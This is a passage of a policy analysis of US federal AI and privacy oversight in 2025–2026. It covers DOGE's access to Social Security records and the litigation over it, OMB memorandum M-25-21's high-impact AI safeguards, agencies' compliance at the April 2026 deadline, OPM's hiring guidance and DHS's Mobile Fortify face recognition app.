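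The lawsuit produced a PIA, but there is no sign that the PIA changed the system. OPM shut the system down in August 2025. The inspector general sent OPM a draft of the report on August 4, and OPM announced the end of the weekly emails on August 5. OPM says its director had made the decision before receiving the draft. That may be true, since most of the enthusiasm for the emails had presumably faded after Musk left, but the inspector general is more likely than the PIA to have influenced the decision.

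### A judge puts Social Security's own rules back

The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds birth dates, bank details and earnings for nearly everyone in the country, and medical records for people who apply for disability benefits. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described its normal access rules in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *SSA v. AFSCME* (2025). Employees need a background check and training, and must sign an agreement with penalties for misuse. People looking for fraud normally start with anonymized data and open individual files only when something looks suspicious.

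DOGE staff got broader access than almost anyone at the agency, an appeals judge wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). Two unions and a retirees' group sued in February 2025, and for the next year the courts decided what DOGE could see.

| Date | Decision | What DOGE staff could see |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 20, 2025 | The agency's own | Unredacted records on nearly everyone |
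| March 20 | Judge Ellen Hollander's temporary order | No personal data, unless they met her conditions |
| April 17 | Hollander's preliminary injunction | Anonymized data after vetting and training, and particular records for a specific written reason |
| June 6 | Supreme Court suspends the injunction | Whatever the agency gave its DOGE Team |
| April 10, 2026 | Appeals court throws out the injunction | The same, but the agency soon said that it no longer had a DOGE Team |

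Hollander mostly made DOGE follow the rules that applied to everyone else at Social Security. Its staff could not open a named person's file just by saying they were looking for fraud. Her conditions had some effect, as the government later told her that four members of the team had met them. Similarly, at the Treasury, a judge in New York barred DOGE staff from the payment systems in February 2025 and let them back in that spring after the department had trained and vetted them. Both judges got DOGE staff to do what the agencies' own rules should have required on their first day.

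At Social Security, the court order blocking the team's access to records lasted eleven weeks before the Supreme Court suspended it. The majority gave almost no reasons. It listed the usual factors and concluded that the team could have the records "in order for those members to do their work". Three justices disagreed. Jackson argued that the government had never shown how waiting for the lower courts would harm it.

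In April 2026, the appeals court vacated the injunction because the plaintiffs might still win damages or a permanent order later, so they had not shown irreparable harm. But nine judges agreed that the plaintiffs had standing to sue. They compared the harm to the common-law wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs, and said it happened when DOGE staff got access to the records, even if the staff never published or misused them (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*).

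In the census case, the D.C. Circuit had required plaintiffs to show that a missing PIA would lead to a further harmful disclosure. A smaller panel of the Fourth Circuit, the court that decided the Social Security case, had also written that plaintiffs in a parallel dispute "seemingly lack" standing. So the 2026 ruling makes the Privacy Act easier to enforce in the five states the court covers, but it does little for PIAs. It also came more than a year after DOGE first got the data.

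### What Social Security didn't know about its own data

In March 2025 Social Security's officials assured Hollander under oath that the DOGE Team had lost its access, that the team's purpose was to find fraud and waste, and that the agency monitored its network continuously. In January 2026 the Justice Department sent her seven pages of corrections, which Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded to the appeals court. The main ones were:

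- On March 3, 2025, a team member emailed Homeland Security an encrypted file and copied in a DOGE adviser outside the agency. Social Security believes that the file held about 1,000 people's names and addresses, but it can't open the file to check.
- From March 7 to 17, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company's server that the agency had not approved. It doesn't know what they shared or whether the data are still there.
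- On the morning of March 24, four days after Hollander's order, one member was still searching personal records.
- The same day, a member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states.

Social Security has a procedure for reviewing data exchange agreements, but nobody used it for the last item. Nobody outside the team seems to have known about that agreement until November 2025. The agency has found no evidence that the group received any Social Security data. It referred the matter to the office that enforces limits on federal employees' political activity.

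Homeland Security's Privacy Office had missed the ADVISE pilots in much the same way. The Justice Department's corrections don't mention a privacy official. Social Security found the breaches while going through records for an audit and for the unions' lawsuit, and might never have looked otherwise. It found the voter agreement in a separate review.

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Democracy Forward (2026), a legal advocacy group, also complained that the Justice Department had known about the errors for more than a month before telling the court. The appeals court called the admissions "alarming", and in April 2026 Hollander let the plaintiffs start gathering evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Order* (2026). The government filed a motion arguing that the case was moot because the DOGE Team was gone, but Hollander rejected it in June.

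By then it was also clear that the data was being used for more than finding fraud. In April 2025 Social Security listed thousands of immigrants as dead to push them to leave the country. Being on the list can cut a living person off from wages, banks and benefits. DOGE staff had supplied 6,300 names, supposedly of people on a terrorist watch list or with FBI criminal records. Eight were minors, including a 13-year-old. In 2026 a former senior official alleged that members of the administration had also discussed listing millions (Bramwell 2026, *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push*). The listing was the clearest harm to the public in this period, and no assessment prevented it.

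### Officials who refused, left or complained

Michelle King, Social Security's acting commissioner, refused to hand over sensitive records in February 2025 and resigned. She outranked any privacy officer, but her refusal seems to have delayed DOGE very little, because it had the records within weeks.

The tax agency's chief privacy officer, Kathleen Walters, left in April 2025, around the time the agency agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of some people they wanted to deport. The acting commissioner left too. Their departures drew attention to the agreement, but the agency still handed over about 47,000 addresses that August. In November a federal judge in Washington blocked further sharing. It is unclear whether Walters left in protest, since many senior staff were accepting offers to resign that spring. Resignation is also limited as a safeguard because the agency chooses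 the replacement.

Charles Borges, Social Security's chief data officer, went furthest, complaining in August 2025 to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers. He was responsible for keeping the agency's data safe and for compliance with privacy rules, though he was not its privacy official, and his job required him to see who had access to what data. In the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), he alleged that DOGE staff had put a live copy of the agency's master file of Social Security numbers, which covers more than 300 million people, in a cloud account without independent oversight. He had learned of this from colleagues and raised it internally, but knew of no action in response.

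Social Security's own security staff rated the project high risk and warned of a "catastrophic impact" if someone broke in. An official then approved it, saying "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk", according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says*, a repost of a New York Times report. The assessment was accurate and the right people read it, but the project went ahead. AI impact assessments also end with a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

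Borges resigned within days of the complaint. He wrote that the agency's actions against him had made his duties "impossible to perform legally and ethically", according to AP's *Social Security whistleblower who claims DOGE mishandled Americans’ sensitive data resigns*. He did not claim that anyone had broken into the copy, and the agency has maintained that its data are secure.

His complaint had some effect on what became public. *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data*, from Rep. Larson's office, points out that he had described the use of Cloudflare five months before the government admitted it. The government's filing doesn't mention him. The records behind it reached the agency's reviewers in October 2025 or later, so his complaint may have prompted the search for them. But the plaintiffs were already pressing for evidence, and an audit was under way.

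There is less sign that anything changed inside the agency. In July 2026 two Democratic senators wrote that Social Security still could not say for certain what data the team had shared, according to FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026). Another whistleblower had claimed that a former DOGE member took Social Security data to a new job, which the government dismissed as unconfirmed. American Oversight sued for records about the claim in November 2026, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026). Several DOGE members had taken permanent jobs at Social Security, some of them running its technology. In October the agency announced that it had corrected millions of entries in the same master file. It called this fraud prevention, but at least one group was worried, according to Robles's *SSA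 ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files* (2026).

### The board that could have asked from outside

In theory, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could have continued Borges's work. But in late January 2025, before most of the fights over data had started, Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one Republican on a board that needs three members to act.

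Two of the three removed board members sued. A judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were illegal, but the appeals court put that ruling on hold. Congress had given board members six-year terms without limiting the president's power to fire them, so the case depended on whether the judges thought such a limit was implied. The protections Sinnar had admired, such as the freedom to testify without White House approval, did not help members after they were removed.

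A full board could not have stopped most of what happened, because it covers only counterterrorism and can only make recommendations. But the list of immigrants marked as dead rested partly on a claim about the terrorist watch list, which is within the board's remit, so the board could have asked how a 13-year-old came to be included.

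## 2025 to 2026: AI officers under the rewritten rules

On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced the Biden administration's AI rules with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies still had to stop using risky AI that lacked the required safeguards, and the memorandum gave them one year to put those safeguards in place.

### What OMB asked of the officer

OMB writes that AI officers "will promote AI innovation, adoption, and governance", and tells agencies to "lean forward" on adoption. Even oversight appears mainly as a way to get AI adopted, since the officer's first duty is to promote responsible AI "through a governance and oversight process". But the longest of the officer's ten duties concerns high-impact AI, and includes keeping a central record of which uses qualify.

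Some smaller changes may matter more than the wording. OMB dropped the 2024 rule that AI must be a primary role for a large agency's AI officer, and it no longer says how often the governance board must meet. It also requires agency heads to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI use. Those officials probably know the system best, but they also tend to want it to go ahead. The AI officer may end up mostly recording other people's decisions.

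### Which AI needs safeguards

OMB merged the two 2024 categories, safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, into "high-impact" AI, and listed 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreigners who want to enter the country, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants.

An agency can still decide that a listed use isn't high-impact, but an "appropriate agency official" now makes that decision instead of the AI officer, and notifies the officer in writing. To overrule it, the officer has to notice the case and challenge the decision, whereas under the 2024 rules the program had to ask the officer.

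Whether AI counts as high-impact usually depends on whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision about someone. OMB writes that AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. It adds in a footnote that AI can play a part in such a decision without being a principal basis for it, but doesn't explain how large that part can be.

For each high-impact use, the agency owes seven safeguards:

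| Safeguard | What the agency must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test the AI in a way that reflects real use and plan how to reduce the risks | How well the AI has to do |
| AI impact assessment | Write one before launch and update it periodically | How often to update it |
| Monitoring | Keep testing the AI and have people check it for falling performance and unlawful effects | How often, and whether a check is feasible |
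| Training | Train the staff who use the AI to interpret its output | The schedule |
| Human oversight | Make sure people can intervene and answer for the AI | Whether an automatic fail-safe is practicable |
| Appeals | Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When this is appropriate, and whether an existing process will do |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use their comments | Where this is appropriate |

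Agencies no longer have to show that the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks, look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, or tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them. They still have to describe how they would reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. In the invented fraud example, the 600 honest claimants could still ask for a human review, but the agency wouldn't have to tell them that a model had flagged them.

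In an AI impact assessment, the agency can support the benefit it claims with numbers or a qualitative argument. The assessment should also refer to any privacy impact assessment and any waivers. The agency must show the independent reviewer's comments to the person who accepts the risk, but that person can sign without answering them. OMB doesn't require agencies to publish AI impact assessments, though they must publish most privacy impact assessments.

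### Pilots, waivers and the council

Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are exempt from the safeguards, but OMB gives no numbers for either limit. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to these pilots where practicable, and people should be able to opt in and out when possible.

The waiver procedure is much the same as in 2024, including the grounds, the 30-day report to OMB and the published summaries. The AI officer must confirm every year that each waiver is still valid, and an agency with no waivers or exempted uses must say so publicly.

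Under the 2024 rules, an agency could ask OMB for more time, and OMB approved five extensions for Homeland Security, according to FedScoop. M-25-21 contains no extension procedure. An agency that was going to miss the new deadline could waive a safeguard, decide that the use wasn't high-impact, turn it back into a pilot, or end it.

OMB also chairs a council of AI officers from the CFO Act agencies, with members from the White House science office and the intelligence director's office. The council coordinates AI work and circulates templates and good examples. It will expire in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

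### What agencies had published before the deadline

Agencies had to publish plans for complying with the memorandum by September 30, 2025. FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 AI strategies from 22 agencies, while all 24 CFO Act agencies had published a plan in 2024. A 43-day government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 may explain some of the gap.

The shutdown also delayed the yearly inventories of AI uses until late January 2026. OMB had published its instructions for these inventories in earlier years, but this time they became public only because a reporter obtained a copy, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Outsiders therefore had less to check the inventories against. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes the inventories for describing most uses in a single sentence.

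Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in the combined 2025 inventory. That is 12%, whereas agencies had classified 16.5% of uses (351) as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

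### April 3, 2026

Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The table summarizes the main answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | FedScoop reported no gaps |
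| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | The number of uses it ended |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails | The independent review, and finished plans for monitoring |
| State | Retired a pilot and kept two high-impact uses | Information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Decided that a records system wasn't high-impact after all | Some safeguards for its one remaining high-impact use |
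| Energy | Decided the same about both of its high-impact uses in operation, Microsoft's Copilot assistants at a national laboratory | A reply to FedScoop |
| General Services Administration | Said that it had not had to end any use | Risk levels for any of its uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | Published no update | Everything that an update would have covered |

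NASA's spokesperson contradicted the agency's own inventory, so an agency's statement that it complied isn't strong evidence that it did. Homeland Security could cite a partial shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days, and it published its update in July. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working toward similar safeguards since March 2024.

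The number of completed assessments is unknown. By Brookings's figure, at most 15% of high-impact uses in operation had complete entries, or fewer than 70 even if all 445 were in operation. Yet Veterans Affairs alone filled in the fields for 90. Either Brookings used entries from before that update, or some of the 90 still recorded unfinished work. In both cases, the deadline led the department to document many safeguards in a few weeks.

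The agencies named at least five high-impact uses they had retired or moved back to an earlier stage, four at Veterans Affairs and one at State. Homeland Security listed four more retirements in July, not all of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Moving a tool back to pre-deployment is a real change if staff stop using it, but an inventory can't prove that they did. FedScoop didn't report that an AI officer had ordered any of these changes, or that OMB had forced an agency to stop.

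The only waiver FedScoop described was at the Energy Department, whose AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver. Agencies far more often avoided the requirements for high-impact AI by deciding that a use wasn't high-impact. They did this for 110 uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact cases, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

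Many of those 110 decisions may be correct. But only the AI officer can sign a waiver, while any appropriate official can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact. The officers' most distinctive power hardly came into play, because programs rarely needed to ask for it. (In October 2026 Homeland Security gave its own officer much broader waiver powers, as FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported.)

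### How a use stops being high-impact

The Department of Health and Human Services reported nearly 450 AI uses, more than any other agency, and called two of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* Veterans Affairs called 59% of its uses high-impact. The health department includes research bodies whose AI may not affect anyone directly. FedScoop couldn't tell whether the department had misclassified any uses, but some of those it left out of the high-impact category are surprising.

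One is a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts details from the notices border officers send when they separate a child from a parent. The department called it safety-impacting in 2024. For 2025, the department wrote that the tool only pulls out data points and isn't a principal basis for a decision. That may be accurate, but staff use the data to check whether the border agency has sent all the required information about the parents, and a wrong detail could slow that check. The department also plans to use AI for a first round of scoring on nursing scholarship applicants' essays. The inventory doesn't list that use as presumed high-impact, although OMB's definition covers access to education.

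Agencies still labeled most of their risky AI high-impact in 2025. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those flagged as risky in 2024, about 85%, were still labeled high-impact. Agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. They justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision.

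Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy and later co-wrote a paper on the OMB memoranda, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine, because most such AI informs a person who then decides. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test is clearer but would cover many more systems, including some that hardly affect the result, and agencies already had trouble documenting the 445.

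### The personnel office's hiring memo

OPM applied the principal basis test to hiring in August 2026. It wanted agencies to use more AI because filling a federal job took 87 days on average. According to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) starts from the fact that OMB presumes the screening of job applicants to be high-impact. It then argues, roughly, as follows:

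1. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.
2. What counts is the justification for the decision, and a human signature alone doesn't settle that.
3. If an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and decides from them, the documents and the official's judgment justify the decision.
4. The AI's summary or recommendation is then generally not a principal basis, so the safeguards don't apply.

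OPM concludes that four uses are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking the file before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring. It says the same of even AI that scores and ranks candidates, if an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's own answers. But if officials just approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact and the safeguards apply. Agencies must still check that AI applies veterans' preference correctly, and OPM expects them to check samples of AI screening results for accuracy.

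OPM consulted OMB but reached its own conclusions, and each agency has to make its own decision. OPM supplied a model text for that decision, with brackets to fill in. The model text saves effort for an agency with a good process, but an AI officer who receives ten nearly identical notices will learn little from them about what each office does.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that Anex-Ries called the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, but worried that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. OPM's logic in steps 1 to 3 is reasonable, but it depends on officials actually reviewing the documents, and they may not.

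If 1,000 people apply for a set of jobs and a human resources specialist needs six minutes to read each file, the reading takes 100 hours. Reading AI summaries instead, at one minute each, takes about 17. But to keep the AI from being high-impact, the specialist has to evaluate the whole file, which brings the total back toward 100 hours, though the AI can save some time by pointing to the right pages. The agency saves the most time if its staff skip the review that exempts the AI from the safeguards.

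An outsider would have trouble noticing a cursory review. An agency can describe the review in its written decision before the tool goes live, and a specialist who barely glanced at the file can still record an independent conclusion. OPM plans to cover AI when it audits how agencies examine applicants, and its auditors could catch cursory reviews if they compare the conclusions with the files or ask how long each review took. Without the label, however, the agency doesn't have to run the test before launch that would show how many qualified people the AI misses.

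### Too few people to check

The same trade-off came up at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, was asked about keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks what AI does. He called it "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026).

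Rojas isn't the Agriculture Department's AI officer, and he was talking mostly about AI agents in IT and network security. He wanted those agents to have minimal privileges and to report back to people. A Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event favored keeping humans in the loop. So the remark doesn't show that the department has dropped a required human review. But human review is both one of OMB's seven safeguards and OPM's reason for not applying them. Under OPM's reasoning, if an agency can't afford reviewers, its AI becomes high-impact, and the agency must then provide human oversight that it can't afford.

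Agencies are also short of AI specialists. Brookings found that they posted 318 technical jobs mentioning AI skills in 2024, and only 160 full-time openings requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. At least a quarter of the AI jobs it counted since 2016 were posted in 2024 or later, so many of the people hired for them were probably still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when the administration cut the workforce in early 2025. Brookings couldn't tell how many had left.

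Nobody outside government can properly count vacancies or turnover among the AI officers either. An agency has to tell OMB within 30 days when its officer changes or the post falls vacant, but it doesn't have to tell the public. The White House's AI website used to list the officers by agency and no longer does. The department that reported the most AI uses, Health and Human Services, said in a press release that an acting chief AI officer, Clark Minor, led its AI strategy. An acting officer has the same formal powers as a permanent one, but may be less willing to challenge a classification.

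The shortage probably affects some agencies more than others. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that agencies now have to build more of their own AI governance, and that poorly funded agencies, including some whose tools matter most to people on low incomes, may struggle to do so. By July 2025 GAO had counted 94 AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. Not every requirement applies to every agency, but AI officers with a second job have to keep track of those that apply to theirs. OMB's staff, who write many of the rules, declined to meet GAO for that review.

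### Did the officers speed up adoption?

The officers must also promote the use of AI, and they look better at that than at preventing harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites the federal chief information officer as saying that agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI from 2023 to 2024, the period in which they named their officers. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reported that the number of uses rose from 571 to 1,110 at 11 agencies GAO examined more closely.

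Agencies reported more AI uses again in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 to 3,611. Brookings gives 69%, because it measures from the later 2024 count of 2,133.

Agencies also got shared tools and quicker ways to buy AI. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology has changed. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that any agency can use. It also built USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. More than three quarters of the CFO Act agencies said they had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to an OMB official. A State Department official estimated that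 the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week.

It is hard to say how much of this the AI officers caused. Agencies had to name them by late May 2024, and OMB's combined inventory for that year came out in December, so many of the uses it lists must have been under way before the officers started. At the 11 agencies, generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, nearly half of the whole increase. Chatbots had become good and easy to get over the same period, and agencies would probably have wanted them even without the new officers.

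Better reporting also explains part of the growth. NASA reported 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but it told FedScoop that its actual use hadn't changed much and that it was now including research projects it had previously left out. NASA accounted for more than a quarter of the government's increase that year. Nearly 60% of the uses for which Brookings had information were still pilots or hadn't launched, so the inventories mix services that people rely on with projects that agencies may never finish.

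Vendors sometimes added AI that agencies had not requested, as when the supplier of GSA's building maintenance software added a chatbot.

Some evidence favors the officers. GSA told GAO that its AI, privacy and cybersecurity chiefs worked closely together on USAi, which gave the project expertise that other purchases lacked. Government technologists told Brookings that their projects succeeded when a supervisor explicitly allowed them to experiment, and that White House directives had given them cover. An AI officer who sits on a board with the deputy secretary is well placed to offer that kind of protection. Officers probably helped some projects, particularly where staff were nervous, but the overall growth doesn't measure how much. Nobody seems to have compared adoption at agencies with full-time officers and agencies with part-time ones, or before and after a strong officer left.

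### Lessons that nobody wrote down

If the officers were steering adoption, they would probably make sure that agencies learned from one another's purchases. OMB told their council to share templates and good examples, and a companion memorandum tells agencies to use a GSA website to share what they learn about buying AI. For its 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, and found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting these lessons. Officials said that their policies didn't require it, and that they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

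Veterans Affairs, for example, had bought software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. In January 2023, before it had an AI officer, the department made a sound decision to drop the software because the improvement over existing methods didn't justify the cost. But it didn't document what it had learned, which could have helped the people running its several other AI purchases for preventing suicide.

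The AI officers can't fairly be blamed for most of this, because many of the contracts GAO reviewed, which date from 2018 to early 2025, are older than the post. But in September 2025, 18 months after OMB's first AI memorandum, the four agencies still had no rule about collecting lessons. GAO addressed its recommendations to the officials in charge of purchasing or management, not to AI officers, and all four agencies agreed to them.

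GAO did not see AI purchasing as mainly the AI officer's responsibility, and often it isn't. The officer advises on AI spending, but other people write the contracts. Contract terms often determine what an agency can later check. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share a damage-detection model's results with state partners because the agency hadn't obtained the necessary data rights. An officer who first sees a system when it needs an impact assessment is too late to fix missing rights like these.

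In March 2026 GAO also published its findings on privacy in OMB's AI guidance. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the guidance fully addressed two of the ten challenges on GAO's list and partially addressed the other eight. OMB had not clearly told agencies how to audit AI that handles sensitive information, or how to separate sensitive data from model training data. GAO rated only the text of the guidance, so it did not establish that any agency had mishandled data as a result, and an AI officer who works with a good privacy officer may not need the missing instructions.

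GAO also wanted OMB to add questions about AI to the privacy impact assessment. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to refer to the privacy assessment in their AI impact assessments, but its instructions for writing the privacy assessment date from 2003. An agency can therefore follow both sets of instructions without asking whether its model might reveal personal details from its training data. OMB does say in a passage of M-25-21 about sharing data that agencies "should" assess that risk.

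## 2023 to October 2026: AI and privacy officers at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has been required to have a chief privacy officer since 2002, and its immigration and border agencies use some of the government's most intrusive AI. In September 2023, about six weeks before President Biden ordered agencies to name chief AI officers, DHS gave that job to its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, according to Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023). The department's privacy and AI officers have therefore had three years to deal with the same systems.

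### Two policies from 2023

The department released two policies along with Hysen's appointment. One covered how its agencies buy and use AI, which Congress had required in the defense act for fiscal 2023, as Federal News Network reported. The other, Directive 026-11, covered face recognition and was much more specific. The State of Illinois (2026), which later sued the department over immigration raids, lists its main requirements:

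- Staff had to test every use for bias.
- Citizens could generally opt out unless the purpose was law enforcement.
- Officers could not take enforcement action on the basis of a face match alone.
- The Privacy Office, the civil rights office and the chief information officer's staff had to review every new and existing use.

The last of these guaranteed that two advisory offices would be notified of every system, but the offices had few resources to act on the notices. An inspector general's audit recommended that the Privacy Office start formally tracking its required compliance reviews and that the civil rights office secure enough resources to oversee AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

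Program offices also had a history of bypassing the privacy staff. Under the department's rules, any technology that handles personal data needs a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that privacy staff use to decide whether a full PIA is required. After the inspector general looked into the department's purchases of location data, EPIC argued in *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* that the department had ignored its own policies.

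By the end of 2024 the department had shut down several AI programs, including one that looked for fraud in asylum applications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*. OMB's December 1 deadline for stopping noncompliant AI may well have contributed. But the department also cut the share of its AI uses that it counted as rights-impacting or safety-impacting from 33% to 20%, New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reported. It had 158 active uses that December, so the change probably meant the safeguards no longer applied to about 20 systems.

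### The closure of the civil rights office

In March 2025 the department sent layoff notices to everyone in the civil rights office and in two ombudsman's offices that handled immigration problems. About 300 people were apparently losing their jobs, according to Schlanger's *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*.

A department spokeswoman said the offices "have obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles" and often acted as internal adversaries. Schlanger replied that Congress had created the civil rights office to slow down operations that threatened people's rights. The spokeswoman's complaint is some of the better evidence that the office mattered, since an agency has little reason to accuse a purely symbolic office of obstruction. But it could also have been a pretext, because Project 2025, a conservative policy plan from before the election, had already proposed shrinking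 the office to the legal minimum.

Congress had tried to prevent something like this. Since 2007 the law has required the department to give the head of the office enough staff and information, as well as advance notice of new policies. Congress also often gave the office more money than the department had requested. According to Schlanger, the administration responded that the law refers to an "Officer" for civil rights, not an office. She calls that nonsense because one person could not do all the work the law assigns. Her reading is the more natural one, but the department sent the layoff notices anyway. OMB's AI rules also require an officer rather than an office.

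The Privacy Office survived, and the department still publishes privacy impact assessments. In August 2026, *DHS privacy assessment reveals scope of Secret Service HELIX surveillance system* (Kimery, 2026) used one to describe how the Secret Service can build face recognition galleries from photographs it holds.

But the Privacy Office had fewer rules to apply. According to Illinois, the department had rescinded Directive 026-11 by February 14, 2025. About eleven days later, the department marked its privacy policy for mobile apps as "archived content" on its website, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*. That account relies on a lawsuit EPIC filed in July 2026. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the administration removed many of the department's internal limits on face recognition and on keeping records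 of protesters.

### Mobile Fortify

With both policies gone, the department introduced a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed it, and officers there and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use it to identify people they stop. It works roughly like this:

1. An officer photographs someone's face, and CBP's systems compare the picture with photographs from passports, visas and border crossings.
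2. If nothing matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for those.
3. A match can bring up the person's name, birth date, relatives and possible citizenship status.
4. CBP stores the face photo, any fingerprints and the location for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen and nothing matched.

These details come from the app's privacy threshold analysis, which Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes at length. Illinois puts the number of uses by January 2026 at more than 100,000. Its complaint also allows a comparison with the system that CBP had built for ports of entry, whose photographs the app searches:

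| | Face recognition at the border | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Where officers use it | Ports of entry and exit | Anywhere |
| Can citizens refuse? | Yes | No |
| How long CBP keeps a citizen's photo | Until it has verified the person's identity | 15 years |
| PIA | 49 pages, published in 2018 | None of its own |

### What the privacy officers did

ICE and CBP privacy staff prepared the threshold analysis together, according to Reason's *Don't Want ICE to Scan Your Face* (2025). Most accounts date it to February 2025, though a letter from advocacy groups dates it to May 12. ICE started using the app on May 20, so on either date the privacy staff knew about it beforehand, unlike with the ADVISE pilots.

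The privacy officers called the app "privacy sensitive" and wrote that it "requires a Privacy Impact Assessment" and a public notice under the Privacy Act. They then decided that existing documents were enough, including a 2019 assessment for a database that ICE uses to process arrests and deportations.

In November 2025, EPIC (2025) and 24 other groups objected in a letter to Roman Jankowski, the department's chief privacy officer. They pointed out that the 2019 assessment covered biometrics from people under investigation or subject to deportation, but officers can point the app at anyone they meet. According to the threshold analysis, officers will scan citizens, which the 2019 assessment did not cover. This weakens any argument by the department that only the phone is new because the databases behind it already existed.

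It isn't clear whether Jankowski's office approved any of this. By late 2023 the department required the chief privacy officer to sign off on every authorization to operate. ICE's inventory entry for the app lists an authorization and two CBP systems. If the app ran under those systems' authorizations, the department may not have needed a new signature.

As O'Connor Kelly had wanted, privacy officers inside the operating units heard about the project early. They identified the right requirement, but the app went into use without it. They may have won design changes in earlier drafts, but the published accounts don't mention any. The public couldn't read the analysis until 404 Media obtained it through a records request, more than five months after the launch (*You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*).

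### What the AI process did

In January 2026 DHS correctly listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact in its *AI Use Case Inventory*, so all seven of OMB's safeguards applied. ICE had finished none of them, and its entry marks the testing, AI impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safe and appeals process as "in progress". ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the assessment.

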